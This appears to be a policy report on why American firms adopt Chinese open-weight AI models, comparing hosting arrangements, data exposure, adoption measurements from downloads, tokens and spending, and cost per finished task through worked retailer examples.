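# Cheap foreign open-weight AI models: why firms adopt them and what that means for national security

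## What does it mean for a firm to adopt a foreign open-weight model?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. A company that wants software to answer customers, summarise documents or write code can pay for each use of a model that the developer keeps, or it can download an open-weight model and run that. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, and American firms large and small now build products on them. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warned that the country was repeating the mistake it had made with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. Small US carriers bought their equipment because it was affordable, and Congress later paid to remove it.

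Whether the comparison is fair depends a good deal on how a firm uses the model. "Using a Chinese model" covers several arrangements, some of which share little beyond the model's name.

### What a firm downloads

A large language model is a collection of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well (Scientific American, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). To use the model, somebody has to load the file onto suitable hardware and run it. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and whoever runs it is the host.

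Models process text in tokens, units of roughly a short word, and hosts charge by the million. At release, Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. Suppose a customer writes to a furniture retailer in Ohio to complain that a table arrived with a cracked leg. The retailer's software adds the order record and the returns policy, so the model receives perhaps 2,000 tokens, and the reply runs to 300. The input costs 0.6 cents and the output 0.45 cents, about a cent in all.

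The retailer might find the replies too stiff and train the downloaded model further on its own past correspondence. This is called fine-tuning, and it produces a derivative, which is a model made by modifying another. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone on Hugging Face, the website where developers share models. The maker of a derivative can rename it and build it into a product, and the product's buyer may not know which base model is inside. The record of a model's origins is called its provenance, and the House chairmen consider it much harder to trace than a radio on a cell tower.

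### Open-weight, closed and open-source

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so customers of OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude send text to a service and get text back without having the model. Whether a model is open is separate from where it was made, though the debate tends to conflate the two. The American company Meta popularised open weights with its Llama models in 2023, and OpenAI and Google now offer open-weight models while keeping their most capable systems closed.

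An open-weight model also discloses less than a fully open-source one. Programmers can read the source code of open-source software to work out what it does, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion weights that way. A fully open-source model would come with enough code and information about its training for outsiders to study it properly, though researchers still disagree about how much of the training process a developer must disclose to call a model open-source. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes openness as a gradient, which seems right, since most releases fall between the extremes. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that firms should be cautious about models whose provenance they cannot fully examine.

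Licences differ too. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it asked only that companies using it commercially display the model's name if they had more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The K3 licence is stricter. Willison reports that a company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it sells access to models as a service and its group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Our furniture retailer presumably escapes this clause because it only uses the model, but a big cloud company selling access to K3 does not. Moonshot rightly calls K3 "open weight", not open-source.

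### Three ways to answer one complaint

Suppose that by late February 2026 the retailer in the cracked table leg example has chosen DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It can use the model through DeepSeek's own online service, use it through a host in the United States, or run it on its own servers. The model is the same in all three cases, and the reply may well be the same word for word.

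#### Through the developer's own service

The retailer opens an account, pays in advance, and has its software send the 2,000 tokens to DeepSeek, which runs the model and returns the answer. DeepSeek therefore receives everything in the request, including the complaint, the customer's name and address, and the order. DeepSeek's (2025) platform terms make the retailer responsible for telling customers how their data will be handled and for having a legal basis to pass the data on. The terms set no deadline for DeepSeek to delete the text, and they place disputes under Chinese law.

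DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy that it stores personal data in China and uses what people type to train and improve its models. The policy covers people who use DeepSeek's own app and website but expressly excludes the customers of businesses that build on the platform. The woman with the broken table therefore can't learn from it what happens to her complaint.

DeepSeek also decides which model produces the answer, and it can end the service. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) shows how often the service changes. In February, requests addressed to the model name "deepseek-chat" went to V3.2. From 24 April they went to a different model, V4-Flash, and DeepSeek scheduled the name for removal on 24 July. It introduced separate peak and off-peak prices in August, then cut prices in September when it released a newer model. Such changes are ordinary (closed American services also retire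 models), but a retailer that had carefully tested its replies in February would have had to test them again in April, even if it didn't want a new model.

#### Through a host in the firm's own country

On 10 February 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, added DeepSeek's V3.2 to Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) lists five more, from Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba. If the retailer uses Bedrock, the complaint goes to computers that AWS runs. DeepSeek doesn't see it, because the models' developers have no access to the accounts in which AWS deploys them, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

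AWS itself may keep prompts and answers to detect abuse, depending on the model, according to its *Data retention*. A customer can switch retention off, but Bedrock then refuses requests to any model that requires retention. So the retailer has to trust AWS instead of DeepSeek, but it can sue AWS in its home country.

DeepSeek cannot alter or recall the copy on AWS's machines, but AWS can stop offering it. A domestic host may also not offer the model a firm wants. *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026), a deployment guide, checked the flagship models of five Chinese developers in August 2026 and found that customers could not upload any of them to AWS's Bedrock service themselves, because AWS's list of supported designs did not include the models' internal designs.

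The retailer pays AWS for this, and the licence determines whether the developer gets any of the money. Under a permissive licence, the developer earns nothing. K3's licence, however, requires a host as large as AWS to reach an agreement with Moonshot first, and Moonshot can ask for payment as part of it.

Firms that buy through a marketplace need to check which company hosts the model. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many different hosts, was offering K3 from seven of them on the day Moonshot published the weights. Knowing that a firm uses K3 through OpenRouter is therefore not enough to know which company can read its customers' complaints.

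#### On the firm's own servers

Here the retailer downloads the weights and runs them on machines it owns, or rents and controls. The complaint stays inside the company, so DeepSeek does not see it. DeepSeek also receives no payment, which is one reason sales figures are a poor measure of how widely firms use these models. The retailer pays for hardware, electricity and engineers instead.

The retailer keeps using V3.2 until it chooses to replace it. As IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out, a firm can go on using a downloaded model even if the developer changes the terms for later versions. A licence may still bind the firm, but the developer would have to enforce it in court because it can't disable the model remotely. But the retailer also misses every improvement and correction until it downloads and tests a new version.

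Landay raised the worry that such models might "phone home" with a firm's data. A file of weights cannot open a network connection by itself, but the software around it can, particularly if the firm lets the model browse the web or run code. The complaint therefore stays inside the company only as long as the retailer controls what its servers may connect to.

Running the model in Ohio instead of Hangzhou changes who can read the complaint, but not how the model was trained. If DeepSeek's training choices made V3.2 slant certain answers, or write worse code in certain circumstances, the retailer's copy will do the same. The House chairmen rely heavily on this point when they argue that a firm imports its supplier's "priorities, assumptions, and choices" along with the model. How large that influence is in practice is an empirical question, separate from the question of where the data goes.

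### The developers, and foreign to whom

Five Chinese developers often come up in the American debate. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, and MiniMax name their models after themselves. Moonshot AI makes Kimi. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models and is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The list restricts what others may sell to Zhipu but does not itself bar Americans from using its models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* also names Tencent and Xiaomi among the developers whose open-weight models were most used on OpenRouter in July 2026.

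In Washington, a "foreign" model means a Chinese one, but GPT and Claude are also foreign to a retailer in Lyon or Pune. In one respect they leave the firm more exposed than Qwen does, because it can use the closed American models only as a service that the supplier can reprice or withdraw, while it can keep running a downloaded copy of Qwen. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a discussion document from India's Takshashila Institution, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) list undermining the revenue of the leading American laboratories as one of China's motives, which from India's perspective is a contest between two foreign suppliers.

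Europeans who use DeepSeek's chatbot send data directly to servers in China, without an EU company as intermediary, as IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* describes. A firm can avoid this by using a DeepSeek model in one of AWS's European data centres, though the host is still an American company. AWS promises to keep the data within the EU and not to share it with the developer.

### From DeepSeek R1 to the House report

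- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, a model that drew worldwide attention to China's open-weight strategy.
- 24 April 2026: DeepSeek added its V4 models to its service.
- 29 April 2026: The two House committees opened a joint investigation into American firms' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax.
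- 16 July 2026: Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which within a day had displaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). (Scientific American dates the launch to 17 July.) The weights followed on 27 July.
- July 2026: Both governments signalled limits. As Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* recounts, US officials indicated that they would act against Chinese AI companies, while Beijing was apparently weighing export restrictions on its own models.
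- September 2026: Three US security agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI, in a joint advisory (2026), accused six Chinese developers, including the five above, of large-scale distillation, that is, of training their models on the outputs of American ones in order to copy their abilities.
- 20 November 2026: The House committees published their report. They had also looked into whether American firms must choose between costly or proprietary US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, as the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) put it.

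A firm that picks a cheap foreign model considers its own savings and risks, but not any harm its choice may do to national security. Should the government restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models, or help American developers release open models that firms would choose even without restrictions?

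## How widely are Chinese open-weight models used, and how good are the measurements?

The case for restrictions or incentives depends partly on how many American firms use these models, and nobody has counted those firms. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China found in their November report that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track. A firm that downloads a model doesn't have to tell anyone. Researchers therefore work from indirect evidence such as downloads, tokens, payments and published papers. Their estimates of the Chinese share range from under 4% to over 70%, depending on which measure they use and what they divide it by.

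### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2025, American models had 177 million total downloads and Chinese models had 97 million. Chinese models overtook them at the end of July 2025, and by March 2026 the totals were 1.15 billion for Chinese models and 723 million for American ones. Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million of the Chinese total.

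These numbers are far larger than the number of people or firms using the models, because a download here is any request to Hugging Face for a model's files, including requests by software. Suppose the furniture retailer's automated tests download a small Qwen model every time a programmer changes a line of code. Forty changes a day would produce 1,200 downloads a month, none of them to serve customers. The model that answers customers may be counted only once, because the retailer downloads it once and then runs it from its own servers. A cloud company that keeps one copy for thousands of customers may also be counted only once.

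Small models suit automated testing because they load quickly and cost little to run. Lambert and Brand report that a model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets ten to fifty times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, and that models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about 75% of the downloads they tracked. By late May 2026, one Qwen model with two billion weights had 207 million downloads, while DeepSeek's R1, the most downloaded of the very largest models, had 25 million.

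China is very likely ahead in downloads, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Qwen's lead over other developers comes mainly from its small models, so automated downloads probably inflate the Chinese total more than the American one. Uneven data cleaning may also exaggerate the gap. Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from their figures up to July 2025 but not afterwards, when the Chinese lead grew from 23 million downloads to 428 million.

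Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs to correct for some of this in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They counted at most one download per user per day, which would reduce the retailer's forty daily tests to one. They also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because old software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%. Both shares look small because the study covers 851,000 models of every kind, including image generators, and because more than half the downloads went to models from unaffiliated users and international online communities, many of whom repackage other developers' work. DeepSeek had a larger share than Qwen (9.6% to 4.6%), whereas Lambert and Brand ranked Qwen ahead of DeepSeek.

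More recently, a press article quoted in September by DSHR's Blog (2026) put Chinese models at 41.4% of generative-model downloads on Hugging Face, five percentage points more than American models. All three counts put China ahead of the United States, by 59% in Lambert and Brand's count, 14% in the press article's, and 8% in Longpre and colleagues'. Part of the difference is timing, since the Longpre data end in August 2025, just after China took the lead in Lambert and Brand's count.

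### Derivatives and larger models

Making a derivative takes some work, so derivatives are better evidence than downloads that somebody is using a model. Lambert and Brand counted derivatives on Hugging Face that had more than five downloads and whose makers had named the base model. Chinese models were the base for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Qwen alone accounted for 69%. Over roughly the same period, the European share fell from a peak of 58% to 4%.

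However, the count covers only published derivatives, and firms have little reason to publish theirs. If the retailer fine-tunes DeepSeek V3.2 on its old correspondence, it gains nothing by publishing the model and might expose its customers' complaints.

The totals also hide how well some large American models have done. To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric:

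RAM = a model's downloads *t* days after release ÷ the tenth-highest download count in its size class *t* days after release

Two weeks after its release, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had 751,000 downloads. The tenth-highest count at that age among models with one to five billion weights was 84,000, so Qwen3.5-4B scored 8.9. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.2 after one week and 20.3 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super first scored 17.0 and still scored 11.0 after two months. DeepSeek V3.2, the model the retailer chose, scored below 1 for as long as Lambert and Brand tracked it, although by late May it had 16 million downloads, the fourth most among the largest models.

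Some Chinese models also did well by this measure. Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 20.2 after one month, then fell to 7.4 after three. A high score means only that a model beat others of its size, and some size classes have little competition. Still, by late May GPT-OSS 120B had 38 million downloads, more than any other model with over 100 billion weights, Chinese or American. The finding is more credible because it comes from Lambert's ATOM Project, which argues for more investment in American open models and could make that case more easily if the existing ones were failing.

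### Who the users are

Hugging Face's counts cover the whole world, including China, and the published totals don't show where the users are. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) provides evidence on this for scientists. Dunivin searched 21 million research articles for the names of language models, then trained classifiers to exclude papers that only mentioned a model. This left about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had used one.

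Dunivin focuses on papers that used only one family of models, because those researchers had to choose one instead of comparing several. OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9% of these papers in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Open-weight families reached 44.0%, including 22.0% for Qwen. The share using Meta's Llama fell in the last year of the study, so the growth in open-weight use came mostly from Chinese models.

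Researchers' choice of model depends heavily on where they work. After statistical adjustment, 37.1% of the 2026 papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers without a visible link to China. The latter group used other open-weight models twice as often as Chinese ones. Scientists may care less than firms about procurement rules and more about being able to repeat an experiment. But if firms differ by country even half as much, worldwide download figures are a poor guide to which models American companies use.

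### Tokens on OpenRouter

The marketplace OpenRouter publishes how many tokens, a measure of the work models do, each model processes. People quote several percentages from this data, and it is easy to confuse Chinese models' share of *open-model* tokens with their share of *all* tokens. If a firm sends 90 of every 100 tokens to Claude, 7 to DeepSeek and 3 to Llama, Chinese models account for 70% of its open-model tokens but 7% of all its tokens.

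Lambert and Brand calculated that Chinese models' share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the fourteen months to January 2026. OpenRouter gave them data on only the ten most-used open models each month, so a single release can change the result substantially. MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, came out in December 2025 and had 27.2% of open-model tokens by January. Meta's recorded share fell from 37.4% to zero between January and August 2025, which means only that no Llama model was left in the top ten.

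The share of American companies' tokens that goes to Chinese models is more relevant to the debate in Washington. Most articles take their figure from a CNBC report on OpenRouter's data, which Human Progress' *Chinese AI Models Are Gaining Ground with US Companies* quotes directly. In the first half of 2025, American companies on OpenRouter sent 4.5% of their tokens to Chinese models. From 8 February 2026 the share was above 30% every week, with a peak of 46%, as Quartz (2026) also reported in July. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* appeared later, after the launch of Kimi K3. The rise from 46% to 60% may be real growth, or the two figures may be based on different definitions of an American business.

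Chinese open models averaged 13% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens worldwide in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, which describes OpenRouter's own study of 100 trillion tokens. The marketplace has since grown much larger, and processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, as Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports. Six of the nine most-used models that week were Chinese, and they handled 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total. The full Chinese share is probably higher, since models outside the top nine handled another 80 trillion. One version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 65 trillion, nearly a third of the total, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026). That title means that Chinese models are extending their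 lead, but the volume of the leading Chinese models fell by 6.7% that week, while that of the leading American ones rose by almost 30%.

Chinese models had by then led for thirty weeks in a row, so the run began around the start of May. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) dates their first week in the lead to February, while the article quoted on DSHR's Blog says they took the lead in June. Since accounts of one public dataset differ by four months on when the lead changed hands, a difference of a few percentage points between two articles probably means little. The article quoted on DSHR's Blog also says that users in the United States and parts of Europe and Asia now favour Chinese developers on OpenRouter, but these sources offer little else on individual regions.

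OpenRouter's users are not typical firms either. Tunguz, who analysed its weekly data, describes it as a place where developers can switch models quickly and send each request to the best one available. A bank that uses only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, and the retailer can use DeepSeek through AWS, so neither would appear in OpenRouter's figures. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter for their study but chose downloads instead, because OpenRouter has a limited user base and its figures overrepresent models that are hard to get elsewhere.

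Token counts also give some customers far more weight than others. Agents, AI programs that carry out many steps on their own, produce 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to *2026* (2026), a report on business use of AI by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. One company running agents around the clock can therefore count for more than hundreds of retailers using AI to answer complaints.

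The same thing happens on Vercel, a developer platform that also routes requests to many models. In June 2026, open-weight models from all countries accounted for about 29% of the tokens there, but only about one enterprise customer in eight was running one in production. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that the token share had reached 62% by 22 August. After doubling in two months, the share may well halve again if a few large customers switch models.

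### What firms pay for

Ramp provides corporate cards and bill payment, so it can see which suppliers its customers pay. Its data can therefore be used to count firms instead of files or tokens. Сизов (2026) points out in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* that the data cover more than 70,000 American companies but lean towards technology and miss large corporations that manage their spending through other providers.

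Ramp uses payments to platforms that offer many models, including open and Chinese ones, as a proxy for use of Chinese models. It doesn't publish a direct count of the firms using them. Of the firms that spent anything on AI, 4.5% paid such a platform in January 2026 and 5.8% in June, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports 6.4% for August, or 3.6% of all businesses in the data. Ramp thinks the true share for open models is probably lower, because these platforms also sell access to closed models. By comparison, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic in October and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

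The few firms that pay for these platforms spend heavily on AI. In June their median spending was $248 per employee, about 23 times that of the median firm that buys any AI. Of these firms, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. This suggests that firms mostly use the cheaper models in addition to closed ones, and may be using them for work they wouldn't have given to an expensive model.

Menlo Ventures found the same contrast between use and money. Between September 2025 and September 2026, open models rose from 11% to 19% of the tokens that American companies used, while their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%. The report draws on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, and 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, gives the average prices: $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. The price gap is enough to explain the difference:

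(0.19 × $0.13) ÷ (0.19 × $0.13 + 0.81 × $0.70) ≈ 4%

Chinese models received 89% of spending on open models, or about 3.6% of all spending on models. The investor in Anthropic that reported these figures has some reason to prefer a low number, but Ramp's independent data also suggest that the Chinese share is low. So does OpenRouter's breakdown of spending, even though Chinese models process most of the tokens there. In the largest category, writing software, Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro, in second place, received 10.1%, according to 陈.

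Menlo's 19% also helps show how unusual OpenRouter is. American companies on OpenRouter send somewhere between 30% and 60% of their tokens to Chinese models alone, while the companies in Menlo's estimate send 19% to open models from all countries.

Kimi receives 61% of the money spent on open models and Qwen only 3%, even though the Qwen family has 942 million downloads. Firms probably pay hosts to run Kimi, which is too large for most of them to run themselves, and run small Qwen models on their own machines. Some of Qwen's downloads will also be automated tests that no one would pay for. Ranking models by spending gives almost entirely different results from ranking them by downloads. Lambert and Brand's observation that their usage data correlate strongly with downloads holds better for countries than for individual developers.

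The retailer shows why spending data miss so much. If it receives 1,000 complaints a day and each uses 2,300 tokens, it uses 69 million tokens a month. On a platform like OpenRouter, this costs about $9 at the average price of an open model, and Ramp counts the retailer as a user. If the retailer moves the same model and workload to AWS, the $9 becomes part of a bill that also covers its website and stock database. If it runs them on its own servers, Ramp can see at most that it bought a computer.

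IANS reports that Airbnb runs Qwen models on servers in the United States and has paid no Chinese developer. How common this arrangement is among firms is unknown. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that some users run the models themselves but many use paid hosts.

Products built on derivatives are even harder to trace. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that Thomson Reuters announced a document-review model based on Qwen in August 2026, and that Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, has built one on Kimi K3. When a law firm subscribes to Harvey, every dataset based on payments will record the purchase of an American product from an American company, and the law firm probably will too.

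### How many American firms?

Probably fewer than 5% of American firms visibly pay for access to these models. Ramp's 3.6% figure may be too high, because it includes platform customers who use only closed models and its sample over-represents technology companies. However, it leaves out firms that use Chinese models through AWS or directly from the developer. Including them would raise the figure, but hidden hosted use would have to be about ten times the visible use for the total to approach the 40% or more of firms that pay Anthropic or OpenAI.

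Chinese models' share of the work is considerably larger. If they account for 89% of open-model tokens, as they do of open-model spending, they process about 17% of the tokens that American companies use. This estimate is rough because it assumes that Chinese and American open models cost the same per token. It fits Ramp's finding that a small group of firms use AI intensively, give the cheap models a lot of routine work and also keep a closed model. The House chairmen who call the models widely used are right about the volume of work but may be wrong about the number of firms.

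The available data can't set an upper limit on how many firms run a Chinese open-weight model themselves or buy a product that contains one. Lambert and Brand's figure of a billion downloads could reflect tens of thousands of American companies running Qwen in their products, or a few hundred companies and a great many automated tests. A survey could narrow the range for firms that host their own models, since they know what they downloaded. It would work less well for firms that buy a product, such as a law firm using Harvey, which would have to ask the vendor which model the product runs on.

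## How much cheaper are they once the whole cost is counted?

By Menlo Ventures' average prices, American companies pay about 81% less per token for open models than for closed ones. A firm that switches will often save much less, because it also has to pay for someone to check the model's answers and fix mistakes. On hard programming tasks, this extra work can cost enough to make the model with cheaper tokens more expensive overall.

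### List prices

OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek charges $0.15 and $0.60 for V4.1 Flash, according to Yotta Labs (2026), a vendor of AI computing. TechNode (2026) reports matching prices in renminbi. Astra's tokens therefore cost more than sixty times as much. But OpenAI also sells a small closed model, GPT-6 Luna, for less than V4.1 Flash, at $0.10 and $0.50 (Yotta Labs, *GPT-6 Astra Price*, 2026).

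The other prices in the table come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Google Cloud, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* and two pages, *GLM-5.3* and *Kimi*, by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models. The price of Kimi K3.1 Pro is an inference. Artificial Analysis lists its average price for a typical mix of tokens as $1.54, exactly two-thirds of the $2.31 it lists for Kimi K3. Since K3 costs $3 and $15, K3.1 Pro very probably costs $2 and $10.

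| Model | Type | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Date (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Chinese, open-weight | $2.00 (inferred) | $10.00 (inferred) | 21 November | Artificial Analysis |
| GLM-5.3 | Chinese, open-weight | $1.40 | $4.40 | 1 December | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | Chinese, open-weight | $0.66 | $1.98 | 8 September | DeepSeek |
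| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | Chinese, open-weight | $0.15 | $0.60 | 19 October | Yotta Labs |
| GPT-6 Astra | American, closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | October | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | American, closed | $8.00 | $40.00 | November | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Neon | American, closed | $3.00 | $15.00 | 30 November | Google Cloud |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | American, closed | $0.30 | $2.50 | 30 November | Google Cloud |
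| GPT-6 Luna | American, closed | $0.10 | $0.50 | 7 October | Yotta Labs |

DeepSeek doubles its prices at peak times, which in September were 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays. In Ohio in winter, those hours are 8 to 11 p.m. and 1 to 5 a.m., so our furniture retailer would pay the off-peak price throughout its working day.

A firm can avoid sending its data to the developer without paying more. Doubleword, an independent host, charges $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.3, the same as Zhipu. For the July version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, Doubleword charges $0.09 and $0.18, while DeepSeek charged $0.22 and $0.66 in early September, shortly before retiring the model. Artificial Analysis lists 24 competing hosts for GLM-5.3, including the American companies Baseten and Crusoe.

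Firms pay even less if they can wait for answers. Doubleword halves its GLM-5.3 price for jobs that it can take up to 24 hours to finish, and Moonshot charges 60% of its standard price for such batch jobs, according to Kimi's *Model Pricing*. OpenAI also halves its prices for batch work, according to CloudZero, so these discounts hardly change the comparison.

### Why price per token misleads

Tokens from the Chinese model GLM-5.3 cost between a seventh and an eleventh as much as GPT-6 Astra's. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a set of nine difficult tests that includes office work, programming and science, GLM-5.3 cost $5.01 per task. Astra at its highest effort setting cost $6.24, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. GLM-5.3 was therefore only 20% cheaper per task, and it scored 32 to Astra's 57.

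Most of the price advantage disappeared because GLM-5.3 processed far more text. Over the whole index, it used 10.3 billion input tokens and 135 million output tokens, while Astra used 1.68 billion and 54 million. An agent typically sends the history of its work back to the model at every step, so the model processes the same text many times over a long series of steps. Hosts discount this repeated text, called cached input, by 81% for GLM-5.3 and 90% for Astra. At list prices, GLM-5.3's output cost $594 and Astra's $2,715. But even if every input token had received the discount, GLM-5.3's input would have cost about $2,740 and Astra's about $1,680.

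The same thing happens between models from a single developer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, although Anthropic had cut the price of cached input by 75%. OpenAI advertises that it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the comparison with GLM-5.3 supports the claim about tokens.

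Some Chinese models are also very cheap per task. On an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured $0.04 per task for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $0.32 for GLM-5.2, compared with $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. But Kimi K3 cost $0.94, close to the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison highlighted the July version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which cost about $0.028 per task, while several Chinese models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much. A small Qwen model may not be much cheaper than a small closed one. Running the whole index cost $1,336 with Qwen3.8 27B, 18% less than the $1,623 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Artificial Analysis figures that Willison reproduced.

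Slow models also cost money if an employee is waiting for them. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes 38.6 minutes per index task, and Astra takes 22.2 minutes at its highest setting. At its lowest setting, Astra takes 3.6 minutes and costs $1.42 per task, less than half of K3.1 Pro's $3.68, though its results are presumably worse. Moonshot sells a faster version of K3.1 Pro that takes 16.3 minutes and costs $4.42. A slow model can still do good work. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in July, Kimi K3 came second only to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office tasks, though it took nearly an hour per task.

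### Cost per finished task

What a firm wants to know is how much it pays for each piece of work it can actually use:

cost per finished task = (cost per attempt + cost of checking) ÷ success rate + error rate × cost of repair

The success rate is the share of attempts that pass the check. If half pass, the firm needs two attempts on average for each finished task, and it pays for the model and the check on each attempt. The error rate is the share of accepted results that later turn out to be wrong.

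When Artificial Analysis scored models by business area in early November, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra tied at 58 in strategy and operations, but Astra led by 62 to 50 in engineering. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 12 points in operations and 28 in engineering. These scores suggest that firms give up less quality by choosing a Chinese model for routine office work than for programming.

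#### 30,000 support summaries a month

Suppose the retailer wants short summaries of its 1,000 daily complaints so that staff can quickly see what each customer wants. Each summary takes 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. A program then checks the order number and refund against the retailer's records, which costs $0.001 per summary.

The remaining numbers are assumptions. With Kimi and Astra, 99% of summaries pass, and 0.4% of those contain an error. With the small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, 98% pass, and 0.6% of those contain an error. Each error takes an employee eight minutes to fix, which costs $4 at $30 an hour.

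| Model | Tokens, one attempt each | Attempts and checks | Repairs | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $210 | $242 | $480 | $722 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $11 | $41 | $720 | $761 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $14 | $45 | $720 | $765 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,050 | $1,091 | $480 | $1,571 |

Kimi's tokens are 80% cheaper than Astra's, but the retailer's total cost falls by only 54% because repairs cost the same with either model. The saving would disappear if Kimi let through seven more errors per thousand summaries than Astra.

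The differences among the three cheapest models are smaller than the uncertainty in the assumptions. So a retailer that now uses Astra could cut its costs by about half without using a Chinese model, if Luna summarises complaints as well as DeepSeek's model does.

#### 200 difficult programming tasks a month

Suppose the retailer's programmers use the same two large models to fix faults in its stock and ordering software. Artificial Analysis's average costs per task, $3.68 for Kimi and $6.24 for Astra, can serve as estimates of the cost of an attempt, although not all the tasks involve programming. A programmer who costs $80 an hour spends half an hour reviewing each attempt. The engineering scores, 50% for Kimi and 62% for Astra, are not success rates, but treating them as success rates gives a gap of plausible size. With either model, 5% of the accepted fixes later cause a problem that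 takes five hours to repair.

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per finished task | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Cost of the model | $1,472 | $2,013 |
| Programmers' reviews | $16,000 | $12,903 |
| Repairs | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total per month | $21,472 | $18,916 |

Here the ranking reverses, and OpenAI's model costs the retailer less overall than Kimi. The retailer pays OpenAI $541 more than it would for Kimi, but saves about $3,100 of its programmers' time reading failed attempts. Kimi would have to succeed 59% of the time, instead of 50%, to match OpenAI's total cost.

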